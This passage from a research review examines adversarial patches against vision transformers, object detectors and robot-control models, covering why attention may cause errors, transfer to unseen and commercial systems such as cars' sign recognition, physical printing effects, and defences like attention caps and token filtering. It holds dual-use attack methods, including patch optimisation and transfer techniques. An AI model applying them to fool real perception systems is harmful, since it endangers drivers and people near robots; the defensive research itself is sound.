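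Results for AFOG-V, a variant that tries to make all detections disappear, further weaken the case for targeting attention. Yahn and colleagues report that it reduced DINO to an mAP of 1.5 with a ResNet50 backbone, 1.9 with ConvNeXt and 2.4 with Swin-L. Dispersion reduced the same detectors to 4.18, 3.98 and 4.73. Re-ranking lowered mAP more than AFOG-V did on the Swin-L version, as did dispersion on DETR-R50, so neither approach was consistently stronger.

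Jayasundara and colleagues also compared a loss on the logits with a loss on the attention weights. With dispersion, DETR-R50 scored 0.97 under the logit loss and 7.96 under the weight loss. With re-ranking, it scored 1.28 and 7.45. This comparison is better evidence for targeting logits than Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison with Patch-Fool, because it involves no cross-entropy loss that could conflict with the attention loss.

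The logit loss may also have an advantage unrelated to attention. Adding the same amount to all of a query's logits leaves its attention weights unchanged, but can move the logits toward or away from their targets. The logit loss can therefore reward feature changes that don't alter attention.

For patches, the results mainly show that a detector can fail without any one token drawing the attention. They don't show that patches work the same way, because noise over the whole image changes the query, key and value of every token, while a patch in a vision transformer at first changes only the tokens whose tiles it overlaps. They also don't rule out capture as the cause of patch errors, since a detector can fail in more than one way.

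*PatchGuard*, the paper on anomaly detection, reports a correlation between widely spread attention and robustness, which seems to suggest that concentrated attention contributes to the errors. The correlation held in both an ordinary model and one trained on attacked images, and the second model also spread its attention more widely. This doesn't contradict the dispersion result, because a model that has learned to attend broadly may differ in many ways from one whose attention an attacker has flattened.

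### Do attention weights explain outputs?

The question is part of an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The sceptical position takes its name from Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. Papers on attacks still cite it, including *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

Very different attention weights give the same output when the value vectors are alike, so attention maps can highlight different tokens without the difference affecting the output. One can argue that this shows only that the weights are sometimes irrelevant, and that they are part of the explanation for a particular answer if changing them changes that answer.

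On the defender's view, high attention on a patch is a reason to test whether that attention causes the errors, but does not establish that it does. Jiang and colleagues' work on typographic attacks shows why the test is necessary, because the model made fewer errors when they moved high-attention tokens onto a misleading word.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A crossed test would process the same image with and without the patch and record the attention weights in every layer and head. In one run, the model would process the patched image using the weights recorded from the clean one. In the other, it would process the clean image using the weights recorded from the patched one. The explanations predict different results:

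| What causes the error | Patched image, clean weights | Clean image, patched weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of information from the rest of the image | Correct | Wrong |
| Patch content, without extra attention | Wrong | Correct |
| Extra attention and patch content together | Correct | Correct |
| Any disruption of attention | Correct | Wrong |

The first and last rows look the same, so the test would need another condition, in which the clean image receives attention weights that are just as far from normal but don't favour the patch. If those weights also cause errors, then errors don't require attention to be concentrated on the patch.

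The experimenter would have to fix the attention weights in all layers at once. A later layer's values already contain whatever earlier layers gathered, so restoring the weights only in that layer would leave the effects of earlier capture in place. Weights from one image may also cause errors when applied to another, even without an attack. Swapping weights between a clean image and the same image with a harmless grey square would show how many errors the swap itself causes.

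No one seems to have published a test of whether blocking attention to an adversarial patch prevents the errors. The closest experiment concerns backdoors, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to respond to a chosen trigger. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer trained on handwritten digits, using 100 images on which the trigger worked. The trigger's tokens had an average attention weight of 0.71. When they set all attention to those tokens to zero, the trigger still worked on only 3 images. When they instead did this to the other tokens, one at a time, the trigger still worked on an average of 99.3 images.

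Setting the attention to zero also stops the token's content from reaching other tokens, so this test has the same ambiguity as restoring a cell in DETR. Weng and colleagues' repair method comes closer to the first half of the crossed test. It replaces suspicious attention weights with averages from normal images, rescales the others, and leaves the trigger's content in place. They report that this countered backdoors more effectively than existing methods, which suggests that the content needs the extra attention to work. But the model had learned to respond to the trigger during training, so the result may not apply to adversarial patches, which exploit models that nobody has tampered with.

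The two-patch attack on deformable attention in *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), the conference version of Alam and colleagues' paper, offers another way to separate the two effects. Testing the target patch alone would show how much harm its content does when nothing steers attention towards it, but Alam and colleagues report no such result.

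## Do these patches work on unknown models and in the physical world?

Patches that target attention transfer well to closely related models and much less well to others. No one seems to have published a test of such a patch on a complete commercial system. The strongest results so far come from attackers who have the model's weights, make a patch for one known image, edit the image file directly, and need to fool the model only once. Outside the laboratory, a patch has to work on many images, on an unknown model, after printing, and for as long as it is in view.

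### From one image to many

Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool optimise a new patch for every image, so the attacker must know the image in advance. Someone who sticks a patch on a wall can't know exactly what a camera will record, so they need a universal patch.

On some detectors, a universal patch works nearly as well as one made for a single image. Saha and colleagues' single-image patches lowered YOLOv2's mAP by 20.6 points, and their universal patches lowered it by the same amount on new images. But each universal patch had to hide only one class of object and always appeared in the same corner of the image.

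Wang and colleagues optimised their LQA patch, which draws attention from tokens on a person, on 614 pedestrian photographs from the Inria dataset. The patch also worked on other images, lowering the scores of five detectors by an average of 72% on new Inria images and 63% on the more varied COCO photographs. No one seems to have published a universal version of Attention-Fool or Patch-Fool for image classifiers.

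### Querying an unknown model

An attacker without the weights may still be able to send images to the model and read its scores. With that access, Patch-RS makes a random change to the patch, queries the model, and keeps the change if the model's answer gets worse. Lovisotto and colleagues compared it with their gradient attacks, using a 16×16 patch in the top-left corner. The table gives robust accuracy.

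| Model | No attack | Patch-RS | Strongest gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 65.9% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 71.2% | 39.8% |

Lovisotto and colleagues concluded that attacks without gradients are no real alternative for exploiting attention. The gap between random search and gradient attacks depends on which gradient attack is used. The simplest one left ViT-B with 13.5% accuracy, compared with 49.8% under random search. Random search also tends to improve with more queries, so the 49.8% figure doesn't measure how robust ViT-B would be against an attacker who made more of them.

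Even this weaker attack turned about 41% of ViT-B's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 12% of ResNet50's. The transformers' disadvantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on the attacker having the weights, although a patch in the corner does less damage to ResNet50 than one in the centre.

### Transferring a patch between detectors

An attacker who can't query the target can optimise a patch on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are available, and hope it transfers. Wang and colleagues' tests on five models related to DETR are the most direct evidence on whether an attention loss helps patches transfer. LQA transferred best, lowering the average score on the Inria images by 57.7 points.

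An attention loss doesn't guarantee better transfer. Two of the other methods they tested, T-SEA and PNA, aren't designed to attract attention. T-SEA varies the patch's colours, rotation and visibility during optimisation, and randomly alters the surrogate so that the patch doesn't depend on its details. PNA ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights. T-SEA lowered the average score by 37.3 points and PNA by 38.1, while Patch-Fool, which is designed to attract attention from every token, lowered it by slightly less, 35.8.

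Four of the five detectors also have a ResNet50 backbone, so a patch could transfer between them through similar convolutional features as well as through attention.

### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Patches can transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, but their success rates vary widely. *Vision Transformers* tested patches designed for convolutional detectors on four transformers that classified whether an image showed a person. The success rate was 40.0% for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, 66.4% for another ViT, 65.2% for DINOv3 and 99.97% for the original DINO image encoder.

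All four are base-sized transformers with 16×16 tiles, so most of this 60-point range probably comes from how they were trained. *Vision Transformers* does not control for the effect of covering part of the person.

Kumar and Agarwal applied patches made for image classifiers to object detectors, but the patches had little effect. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.9 to 33.6. It fell to 20.9 when they also added natural noise to the images, but their comparison does not include noise alone, so it is unclear how much the patches contributed to the larger drop.

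Patches optimised on detectors seem to transfer better to other detectors. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested several YOLO versions and RT-DETR, and reports large drops in mAP even when the patch came from an entirely different architecture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. Yahn and colleagues write that attacks made on a surrogate do poorly when the target has a different architecture, but they were discussing changes to the whole image, which may depend more on the details of one network than a patch does.

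An attacker can also optimise a patch for both transformers and convolutional networks from the start. *OmniPatch*, by Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, describes a universal patch intended to work on models of both kinds that label every pixel of a road scene.

A fair test of transfer needs a control for each target model, because some models may handle covered objects better than others. Without a control, any loss of accuracy from covering the object looks like successful transfer. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compares the patch's effect on each model with that of a control of the same size.

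### Patches against robot policies

The largest recent tests of transfer with an attention objective involve vision-language-action models, which control robots. Lu and colleagues optimised universal patches on OpenVLA, partly to draw attention from important instruction words. They tested these patches, which covered 5% of the camera image, on two versions of OpenVLA-oft (OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different recipe) and on π0, which has a different design and training data.

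Each figure in the table is the share of tasks completed over 400 attempts. The researchers made one patch from simulated scenes and another from recordings of real robots, but they ran all these tests in a simulator, including those in columns the paper labels "physical".

| Target model | No patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, trained on all task types | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
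| OpenVLA-oft, one version per task type | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patch from simulated scenes nearly disabled a close relative of the surrogate, but caused only 24 more failures in 400 attempts on π0. With one of the competing patches, π0's completion rate was 93.5%, higher than with no patch, so differences of one or two percentage points are probably due to chance.

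Lu and colleagues explain transfer by a linear relation between the two models' features. Suppose the target's features equal the surrogate's features times a matrix A, plus an error that the patch can change by at most ε. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by a distance D, it moves the target's by at least

σD − ε

where σ is the smallest singular value of A. With D = 10, σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, the target's features must move by at least 3. With σ = 0.1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

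A linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. This supports the idea of shared features, but the map's smallest singular value can still be close to zero even when the average fit is good. A large change in features also may not make the robot fail.

Patch size mattered much more than the attention loss, which had almost no effect. On the separate versions of OpenVLA-oft, the completion rate was 79.75% when a patch made from real recordings covered 3% of the image and 20.75% when it covered 10%.

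In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot policy must first find its own arm in the image, so they try to make the policy mistake the patch for the arm. One loss pushes the features of the patched image away from those of the clean image, with up to three times the weight where the visual encoder's attention is highest. A second loss makes the patch's features resemble those of a robot arm. Neither loss directly rewards attention to the patch.

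In simulation, 11 models were tested with a universal patch optimised on a different model, one version of OpenVLA. They failed 61.6% of the time on average, with 500 attempts on each model. Failure rates differed greatly between model families, and the table averages the published rates within each family.

| Unseen models | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Best earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
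|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 3 versions | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, 4 versions | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 22.7% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, 4 versions | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The OpenVLA versions share the surrogate's architecture, so UniVLA and CronusVLA are a better test of transfer. VLA-Hijack was far stronger than earlier patches on UniVLA, though the failure rate ranged from 25% to 100% depending on the version. On CronusVLA, the failure rate was roughly twice as high as with random noise.

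When Fu, Jiang and colleagues removed the loss that suppresses the arm's features, the failure rate on UniVLA fell to near that of earlier patches. This shows that the loss matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weighting the loss by attention.

The two robot studies disagree about what makes a patch transfer. Patches optimised only to produce wrong movements often end up looking like a robot's gripper or arm. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the patch has become too specific to one robot, while Fu, Jiang and colleagues think it reveals a weakness that all robot-control models of this kind share. The second view fits the results for UniVLA better than those for CronusVLA, and an ordinary picture of an arm had little effect on either model. Neither team compared its patch with the other's.

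### Why printing weakens a patch

A digital patch reaches the model with exactly the pixel values that the optimiser chose. A printed patch passes through ink, light, air and a camera first, and each changes those values:

- A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show.
- A patch 64 pixels wide at 5 metres is only 16 pixels wide at 20 metres, so the camera records it with 256 pixels instead of 4,096 and fine detail disappears.
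- Turning the patch 60° away from the camera halves its apparent width.
- Shade, glare and the camera's automatic exposure change its brightness and contrast.

A patch works best against a vision transformer when it lines up with the tile grid, but a moving camera constantly changes that alignment.

The usual response is to average over transformations. The attacker doesn't maximise the loss for one fixed view but its average over many simulated views:

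p* = arg max over p of the average of loss( f( paste(x, t(p), L) ), y )

The average runs over images x, locations L and random transformations t, such as rotation, scaling or a change in brightness. Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 10 in one of ten views and does nothing in the others, while a second raises it by 3 in all ten. Their averages are 1 and 3, so the search selects the second. The method therefore favors patches that work reliably across views over patches that are very strong in only a few, and it optimizes the patch only for the changes the attacker has simulated.

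### Physical trials

Thys and colleagues designed their person-hiding patch with printing in mind, but their main result, that only 26% of detections survived, comes from patches pasted into photographs. Other trials have used real objects and cameras, two of them with a patch optimised to draw attention:

| Trial | Patch and target | Reported result | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a cupboard and a wall; YOLOv2 | False stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames | No |
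| Zhao and colleagues | 60 cm poster outdoors; YOLOv3 | False object in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Tablet screen filmed by a phone; Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR | Example frames, no success rate | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Patch in front of a real robot | Every attacked run failed | Yes |

Wang and colleagues displayed the LQA patch on a tablet, which avoids a printer's limits on colour. They counted a detection only if it scored above 0.7, so a person whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.65 would count as hidden. They observed that lighting, viewing angle and the choice of display strongly affected how well the patch worked, but didn't measure these effects.

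Lu and colleagues ran three robot tasks three times each. If the robot failed all nine runs, its true completion rate with the patch could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. They describe the trial as qualitative and report no comparison with an unoptimised patch, so the failures can't be attributed to the attention loss.

A patch also has to remain visible to the camera. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised patches digitally and then tested them physically against a detector that finds vehicles from above. They found that the patches could be highly effective in digital images, but that their strength in the real world depended on how consistently the camera could see them.

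### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

The broadest test of complete systems is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). The researchers reproduced three published attacks, including those of Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four car models built in 2023 or 2024. They optimised each attack separately on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, put the altered signs on a rooftop car park and drove towards them at 5 mph in sunshine.

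Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with three attacks and two surrogates, for a total of 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. Twenty-eight combinations never worked, and the other two, both against stop sign recognition in the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

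High success rates on research models did not reliably predict success on the cars. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had a published rate of only 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. A commercial system can therefore be more or less vulnerable than research models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of 2023 US sales of cars with this technology. That figure counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. None of the attacks they tested used an attention loss, and they didn't know whether the cars' software contained a transformer.

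### From one frame to a whole system

Researchers usually measure a patch by the share of video frames in which it works, but a car doesn't necessarily react to each frame separately. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still responded as if the sign were there.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. To hide a sign, the patch must work at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it needs to work only once. If a patch succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

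hiding: pⁿ

creating: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten independent moments, a hiding patch that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds against the whole system only 35% of the time, because it has to work at all ten. A patch that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time, since one false sign is enough. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so real moments aren't independent and the actual difference is probably smaller.

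Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this kind of memory. Some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% then succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. One design that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about one.

They suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks on the cars failed. But all six attacks on the car without this memory also failed, and both successes were against a car that had it, so memory can't be the only reason. The patches may not have transferred to most of the cars' detectors.

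A robot's mechanics and control software can also reduce the effect of errors. Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot smooths its movements and can partly compensate for wrong commands, whereas in simulation a wrong command soon leads to failure. But a task involves many movements, and a patch that stays in view can disturb any of them.

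## Can a model limit or remove a patch's influence?

A model can limit a patch's influence by preventing any single token from taking most of the attention, or by finding the patch and altering its pixels or tokens. Both approaches have worked in published tests, but few of those tests included a strong attacker who knew about the defence.

### What a defence has to withstand

In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch with full knowledge of the defence. Suppose a protected model keeps 75% accuracy against patches optimised on the unprotected model. An attacker who knows about the defence can use the same patches or look for better ones, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 75%. Accuracy measured without an adaptive attack, or with a weak one, is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better search might find more damaging patches. A defence guarantees a minimum accuracy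 only if it comes with a proof.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Gu and colleagues proposed Smoothed Attention, which divides every attention logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

α_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

Here z_j is the logit of key j. Dividing by T shrinks the gaps between logits, so the weights become more equal. The table shows the effect on one key among 197 when the other 196 have equal logits.

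| Lead in logit | Weight with T = 1 | Weight with T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 34% |
| 8 | 94% | 71% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 98% |

With this temperature, a patch needs a lead of about 6.9 instead of 5.3 to receive half the attention. But the temperature barely affects a key with a large lead, while it halves the weight of a key with a moderate lead, and that key could just as well belong to a useful part of the object.

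Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.3 on DeiT-S and DeiT-T. They report that smoothing lowered the fooling rate and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images, but give the results only as a plot. Smoothing also helped LeViT, the hybrid of convolution and attention, but barely helped Swin. Gu and colleagues don't say whether they optimised new patches against the smoothed models, so the improvement is best read as an upper bound.

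They also take the improvement as confirmation that attention causes the weakness. The improvement fits that explanation, but changing the temperature alters every attention weight in every layer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weight that the patch receives.

### Capping each attention weight

In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first compared attacks on models that assign a class to every pixel. They used a 150×150 patch in a corner to make each model output a false set of labels chosen in advance. The overlap between the output and those labels, averaged over classes, was 5.9% for a convolutional model, 29.3% for one with Swin's local attention and 74.6% for one with global attention. The models differ in more than their attention, but the ranking agrees with Gu and colleagues'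 results for image classifiers.

Their defence, the Robust Attention Mechanism, replaces each logit z with

z′ = ½ · (z/(1 + |z|) + 1) · log((N − 1) · c/(1 − c))

where N is the number of tokens and c is the largest attention weight allowed. The fraction z/(1 + |z|) always lies between −1 and 1, so z′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. With 197 tokens and c = 0.3, which worked best in their tests, the logarithm is 4.43. Even if one key has the highest possible value and all the others have the lowest, its weight is 84/(84 + 196) = 0.3.

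The mechanism also sets each attention weight to zero with a probability of one half, both in training and in use, which sometimes removes the patch's contribution altogether. Dropping weights at random helped only slightly. On the segmentation model SegFormer, it lowered the match with the attacker's labels from 49.3% to 46.8%, while the cap alone lowered it to 34.1% and both together lowered it to 33.7%.

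Yuan and colleagues compared the full mechanism with Gu and colleagues' temperature method. "Clean" is the score without a patch, measured against the correct labels, and "match" is the score against the attacker's labels, so a lower match is better.

| Model | Clean, original | Clean, temperature | Clean, capped | Match, original | Match, temperature | Match, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
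| Nonlocal, ResNet50 | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% |
| Segmenter, ViT | 49.7% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 70.4% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.4% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 51.7% |
| SeMask, Swin | 49.4% | 45.9% | 48.6% | 30.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| UPerNet, Swin | 47.6% | 47.4% | 46.8% | 22.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |

The cap protected every model better than the temperature did. It lowered the clean score by less than one point, while the temperature lowered it by as much as 4.8 points.

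The output can match few of the attacker's labels and still be mostly wrong. SegFormer labelled 82% of pixels correctly on clean images and 7.6% under attack, and the cap and random dropping raised the score under attack to only 13.9%. When the attacker used a 100×100 patch and accepted any wrong labels, the mechanism raised SegFormer's score against the correct labels from 23.6% to 32.7%, compared with 78.0% without a patch.

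The cap also applies to each token separately, but a large patch covers many tokens. With 197 tokens, four keys at the highest value could together take 64% of a query's attention. The defence did become less effective as the patch grew, reducing the match by 57% for a 100×100 patch but by only 23% for a 175×175 one.

Yuan and colleagues ran ten attacks, including Patch-Fool, Attention-Fool and two adaptive attacks designed against their own defence. Against the protected SegFormer, the adaptive attacks reached a match of about 31%, while AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reached 39.1%. AutoAttack was also the strongest on the protected DeiT and Swin models. An attack that uses knowledge of the defence should do at least as much damage as one that doesn't, so these adaptive attacks were probably far from the strongest possible. The defence lowered AutoAttack's match on SegFormer from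 58.4% to 39.1%, but this reduction is an upper bound on the protection it provides.

### The cost of spreading attention

Limiting the concentration of attention can weaken a transformer's ability to give damaged tiles little weight. This ability probably helps explain why DeiT withstood natural corruption better than a ResNet.

A defence that makes a patch less dominant can make noise, blur or dirt on the lens more harmful, because it can also increase the attention given to damaged tiles. For example, if corruption damages 96 of an image's 196 tiles and the damaged tiles' logits are 3 lower than the others', the damaged tiles receive 4.6% of the attention. Raising the temperature to 1.3 would increase their share to 8.7%, and spreading attention evenly would increase it to 49%. Gu and colleagues' plot of different temperatures covers clean images and adversarial patches but not natural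 corruption, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

When Yuan and colleagues lowered their cap, robustness first improved and then got worse. They attribute the decline to the model no longer distinguishing well between tiles. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack on DETR took this effect to an extreme, succeeding by pushing attention towards a uniform distribution.

Training can also make attention more stable without limiting how concentrated it is. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, train a small second network to choose the 10% of tiles whose replacement with random noise would most disturb the transformer's internal features. They then train the transformer to minimise

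loss = L_class(x) + λ · (1/L) Σ_l |F_l(x) − F_l(x̂)|²

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the same image with the chosen tiles replaced, F_l gives the features after layer l, and L is the number of layers. The second term penalises any change in the features, so the model learns to process the rest of the image as if the noise were not there. The second network keeps searching for more disruptive tiles as the transformer improves.

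In one example image, this training raised the similarity between the attention maps with and without noise from 0.43 to 0.91, where 1 means the maps have the same pattern. On a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it raised accuracy from 92.4% to 94.1% for one transformer and from 93.1% to 94.6% for another. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly.

These gains are for natural corruption, so they are little evidence of robustness to optimised patches. Random noise is also a milder test than an optimised patch. In another example, replacing 10% of the tiles with noise lowered the model's confidence in the correct class from 63.8% to 17.3%, while optimising the same tiles for only five steps lowered it to 3.1%.

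### Do other attention formulas help?

Differential attention computes two tables of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

output = (A₁ − λA₂) V

The factor λ starts at 0.8 and changes during training. The subtraction is meant to cancel irrelevant attention that appears in both tables, but it may not reduce a patch's share. If both tables give the patch a weight of 0.9 and λ is 0.8, the patch's weight falls to 0.18. But each query's weights now sum to 0.2 instead of 1, so the patch still has 90% of the total.

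*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (October 2025) shows that the subtraction can also make attention more sensitive to small changes in the image. The effects of such a change partly cancel if it moves the two tables in the same direction, but add up if it moves them in opposite directions. If both tables are equally sensitive and λ is 0.8, the combined change is 0.2 times that of one table in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. The study argues that training encourages the second case, because the subtraction sharpens attention most when the tables respond in opposite ways.

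The study did test adversarial patches, placing them at random positions and optimising them directly on each model. On the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the success rates were:

| Patch size | Standard attention | Differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| 4×4 | 40.7% | 45.6% |
| 8×8 | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Patches also fooled small transformers with differential attention more often than those without it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DiffCLIP, a version of CLIP that uses differential attention, was more vulnerable to patches than CLIP on COCO, but the two were almost equally vulnerable on ImageNet. Stacking more layers of differential attention made models more resistant to very faint changes over the whole image, but the Tiny ImageNet models already had four layers and were still easier to fool with a patch.

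Yuan and colleagues tested another altered attention formula, which multiplies the scores by learned factors. Agreement with the attacker's labels fell from 40.4% to 33.4% on the Nonlocal model but rose from 70.4% to 75.5% on Segmenter. Neither this formula nor differential attention was designed to limit a single token's influence, and neither gave consistent protection.

### Training on attacked images

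Adversarial training needs no special attention formula, but it is slow. Guo and colleagues estimate that even a five-step attack on each training image makes training take five times as long, and patch attacks often need hundreds of steps. Gu and Jafarnejadsani point out that the training also has to include patches like those the attacker will use.

Adversarial training can fail against patches even when it includes them. Saha and colleagues trained versions of YOLOv2 on patches, but these scored lower than the standard model under new patches. Fu and colleagues had more success with a transformer trained on faint changes to images, but only against attacks on a single tile.

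In Yuan and colleagues' tests on street scenes, DDC-AT, an adversarial training method, protected models about as well as the attention cap. SegFormer scored 32.9% under attack with DDC-AT, 32.7% with the cap and 33.5% with both. DDC-AT took about three times as long to train and lowered the clean score by 1.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the cap.

Training against faint changes can reduce accuracy much more. In the study of differential attention, training on changes of up to 1/255 per pixel lowered the success rate of attacks that use such changes from 85.0% to 43.0% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.0% to 73.8%.

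### Finding suspicious tokens

STRAP-ViT, the defence that Chattopadhyay and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for the patch among the tokens before they enter the first attention layer. It needs no retraining. It applies a softmax to the numbers in each token, which turns them into a probability distribution p, and compares p with q, the average distribution at the same position in clean images. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

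JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For example, if a token had only two entries, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence would be 0.10.

STRAP-ViT then alters the tokens with the highest scores. It can shrink a token's vector, contract it towards a fixed point or pass it through a softmax, and it picks a random combination of these steps each time. Altered tokens carry less information, so the defence alters as few as possible, usually two to eight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that it was enough to alter tokens covering half the patch.

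They tested patches made with GDPA, Brown and colleagues' method, and LaVAN, which adds visible noise to a small region. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Attack and patch size | ViT-B | ViT-B with STRAP-ViT | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Brown and colleagues, 40×40 | 3.6% | 78.8% | 7.2% | 83.9% |
| Brown and colleagues, 50×50 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 5.0% | 83.8% |
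| LaVAN, 40×40 | 7.4% | 79.2% | 13.0% | 83.2% |
| LaVAN, 50×50 | 0.3% | 78.5% | 4.1% | 82.2% |
| GDPA, 40×40 | 31.9% | 77.2% | 37.6% | 81.0% |
| GDPA, 50×50 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 18.7% | 80.6% |

The defence appears to recover nearly all the lost accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list four earlier defences that kept accuracy between 62.6% and 74.3% against 40×40 patches made with Brown and colleagues' method.

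The 2.2-point rise in DINOv2's clean accuracy is hard to explain, because removing information from tokens shouldn't normally improve accuracy. The published tables also contain duplicated rows, which leave only one distinct result for images with several patches. In that test, which used five 25×25 patches, the defence raised accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran an adaptive attack and report that it lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. If they mean percentage points, ViT-B's accuracy could fall to about 65%, well below the 76% to 79% in the table. They don't say which model, patch size or number of steps they used, so it is hard to judge how thorough the attack was. They also didn't test a patch optimised with an attention loss.

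### Filtering several patches at once

A defence that looks for only one patch may miss others in the same image. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) is designed for images with several patches and filters the pixels before the transformer processes them.

Filtered-ViT's filter replaces each pixel with a kind of median of the colours around it. Outliers affect a median less than they affect an average. If five neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 200, their median is 12 and their average is 49. The filter computes this median in windows of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels and combines the three results. It gives more weight to nearby pixels, similar colours and areas with high attention. The transformer then classifies many partial copies of the image, each showing only one band or block, and a vote among these classifications decides the label.

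The filter alone can't remove most patches, so the vote has to limit the effect of what remains. A patch covering 1% of a 224×224 image is about 22 pixels wide, so a 7×7 window near the patch's centre contains only patch pixels.

Khanal and colleagues placed LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet images and compared Filtered-ViT with Smoothed ViT, an earlier method that uses the vote without the filter:

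| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Filtered-ViT, clean | Smoothed ViT, robust | Smoothed ViT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2% | 85.1% | 43.8% | 77.8% |
| Two, 1% each | 51.9% | 84.2% | 42.5% | 76.6% |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3% | 79.8% | 31.2% | 63.3% |
| One, 4% of the image | 36.7% | 67.5% | 35.3% | 64.7% |

Filtered-ViT's advantage in robust accuracy was largest, at 15 points, with four small patches and almost disappeared with one large patch. We would expect this from a filter with small windows.

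Clean accuracy falls as the number of patches increases, though it should not depend on that number because clean images contain no patches. Robust accuracy is stricter than a count of correct answers, because it counts an image only if the correct class wins the vote by a set margin.

Khanal and colleagues report no adaptive attack, so the robust figures are an upper bound on the model's score against one. Testing the model with patches that draw attention would be especially useful because the filter gives more weight to high-attention areas.

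### Repairing the image for a detector

Blacking out a patch may be enough if it is in a corner of the image, but a patch on a person or a sign also hides part of the object. Segment and Recover, which Gu and Jafarnejadsani published in September 2025, is therefore designed to fill in what the patch covered before passing the image to the detector. It works with existing detectors without retraining.

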